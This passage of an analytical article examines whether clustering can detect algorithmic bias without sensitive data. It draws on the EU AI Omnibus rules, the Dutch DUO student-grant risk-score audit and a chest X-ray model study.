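- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
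- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but legislators restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi still complains that the law weakens or complicates safeguards for sensitive data.

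Article 4a permits the organisations it newly covers to test for bias but does not require them to. It also doesn't supply the data, so a bank would still have to persuade customers to state their ethnicity. Under the first condition, a company might struggle to show that it needed sensitive data if clusters were good enough to detect the bias. Evidence that clusters miss disadvantaged groups would strengthen the legal case for collecting those data.

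### The Dutch student grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home but did not live at the address they gave. The score came from a simple rule:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The adjustment applied only to some students over 20. A 19-year-old living 7 km from their parents had 65 points for age and distance. Multiplying this by the education factor, which was 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education and 0.8 for university, gave final scores of 78 and 52 respectively. Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then chose by hand whom to investigate, and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance.

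DUO did not record students' migration background, but journalists found that 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background, as Erasmus Magazine reports in *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues, several of them from the foundation Algorithm Audit, then tested whether clustering could have revealed the problem. Their tool works like this:

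1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one where the outcome varies most. Here the outcome was a high-risk rating.
3. Split that cluster in two by similarity of features. For categories such as type of education, a cluster's centre is the most common value of each feature, and distance is the number of features on which a student differs from it.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an outcome rate no lower than the original cluster's. Repeat from step 2.

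The outcome had little influence on the clusters in this audit, although the tool is meant to isolate people with unusual outcomes. The condition on rates in step 4 is always met, because a cluster's rate is an average of its parts' rates. The order of splitting didn't matter either, because the auditors let the procedure run until no further split was large enough. The high-risk ratings could therefore affect the result only through the minimum cluster size, which the auditors chose from four options by how well the clusters separated high-risk students from the rest.

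The auditors applied the tool to 214,599 students from 2014, using the same three features as the risk score. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

| Cluster | Students | Who is in it | High-risk rating | Non-European background | Share of all students with that background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, typically far from their parents | 3% | 10% | 14% |
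| 2 | 123,203 | More students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% | 51% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More vocational students, closer to their parents | 50% | 41% | 35% |

To guard against the false differences that clustering can create, they formed the clusters from 80% of the students and compared high-risk rates among the other 20%. They also made the significance threshold stricter because they were testing several clusters. Both steps reduced false alarms in their simulations.

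The test found significant differences in ratings for all three clusters, even cluster 2, whose high-risk rate was only 2 points below that of everyone else. Such differences were almost bound to appear, because the score and the clusters used the same features. The test couldn't show whether the ratings were deserved, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students by hand.

### Checking the clusters against official statistics

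The last two columns of the table depend on data from Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors counts for each combination of education, age band and distance, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Every combination fell entirely within one cluster, so the auditors could estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background without seeing any individual's background.

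Using the same statistics, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that the score rated students with a non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. If background had made no difference within each cluster, the ratio would have been about 1.5, by a calculation from the table, so the clusters account for only part of the difference. The comparison groups differ slightly, because the calculation compares students with a non-European background with all other students, including those with a European migration background. Here again, group differences shrink when clusters mix the groups.

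The largest disparity arose after the algorithm had rated students' risk, when staff chose whom to visit at home. They selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Clustering the risk ratings could not have revealed this, because the ratings don't include the staff's choices. The addendum found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but notes that the work instructions could have contributed, for instance by excluding student housing from home visits.

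The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that clusters can point towards a disadvantaged group, but the auditors already knew what they were looking for. The clusters also mostly repeated what was explicit in the scoring rule, which gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. Clustering would probably be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read.

### Deciding where to look and deciding who is owed fairness

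Cluster 3 is a useful place to start an investigation. Of the students in it, 41% have a non-European background, compared with about 19% of everyone in the analysis, so an auditor who investigated it would have had a good chance of discovering the disparity. Algorithm Audit recommends this kind of use in its description of its *unsupervised bias detection* software, with human experts judging whether the treatment is unfair. A false alarm takes up some of the experts' time.

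Requiring equal outcomes across the clusters would be much harder to defend. Suppose DUO had adjusted its scores so that each cluster had the same high-risk rate, about 20%. The rate for the university students in cluster 1 would have risen from 3% to 20%, with no evidence that more of them were misusing the grant. Disparities within clusters could also have remained, and about 65% of the students with a non-European background were outside cluster 3.

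EU law on indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact in the US, also starts from protected groups. It allows a rule that disadvantages one of them only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Vocational students who live near their parents are not a protected group under this law. However, according to PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, the Dutch data protection authority held that treating people differently on any ground without justification is also discrimination. The authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria.

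On this view, the vocational students had a complaint of their own, whatever their background. DUO owed them a good reason for treating them differently, and equal rates would be required only if it had none. A cluster can help an auditor find such cases, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is good enough.

Some of the groups that clustering finds have no plausible claim to equal treatment. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists another use of the tool, on a classifier for disinformation on Twitter, where six experts reviewed the results. Its example of a group that such a tool might flag is defined by a verified profile and a certain number of links in a post. A high error rate for that group may be worth fixing, but it is not obviously unfair to anyone.

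### A chest X-ray model

Bissoto and colleagues tested clustering on a dataset with unusually rich records, which they could check the clusters against. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, 22,281 of which they used for testing. They formed 15 clusters from the model's predictions and image features from a separate, non-medical model. No hospital was using the model, so the study tested the auditing method rather than auditing a deployed system.

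Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, but only from 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray. Part of this difference comes from how the clusters were formed, so it is weaker evidence for clustering than it seems. In the worst cluster, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, but only about 61% of the images showed one, so its accuracy was about 61%. Clustering on a model's predictions tends to put its positive predictions together. Such a cluster will have many false alarms among healthy patients even if the model treats no recognisable group of people badly.

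Other clusters were more informative. Many corresponded to how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, or to medical devices visible in it. One low-accuracy cluster was associated with pacemakers, a link that a hospital could investigate. Some differences remained unexplained. For example, two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy.

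The clusters did not reveal the main racial disparity, and none was significantly associated with Black patients. The model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but correctly cleared only 89% of Black patients without the condition, compared with 94% overall. The gap in detection rates was the largest that Bissoto and colleagues reported for any recorded group. An auditor without data on race could have learned about pacemakers and camera angles from the clusters and still missed the extra false alarms for Black patients.

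### Groups that the clusters miss

The X-ray study revealed this failure only because it had data on race. Most organisations that turn to clustering don't have such data, so when an audit flags nothing, they can't tell whether the model is fair or the audit missed a disadvantaged group.

Checking flagged clusters against official statistics can show that a cluster contains many members of a known group, but not how many other disadvantaged groups are spread across the clusters. In the Dutch case, Statistics Netherlands did not track students whose grandparents were migrants but whose parents were born in the Netherlands, so the addendum counted them as of Dutch origin. Its figures on birthplace and origin also did not show how the score affected other groups, such as disabled students.

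To estimate how often clusters miss a disadvantaged group, researchers would need to start with many known disparities, run the clustering without the group data, and count how many disparities it revealed. Individual case reports can't provide that estimate, especially when auditors choose a case because the discrimination is already known. Clustering revealed a known disparity in the Dutch audit and missed another in the X-ray study, but two cases are far too few for an estimate.

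Official statistics may often be the better option where they exist. Statistics Netherlands' counts showed the twofold disparity in risk ratings without any clustering, and DUO never had to hold data on individual students' backgrounds.
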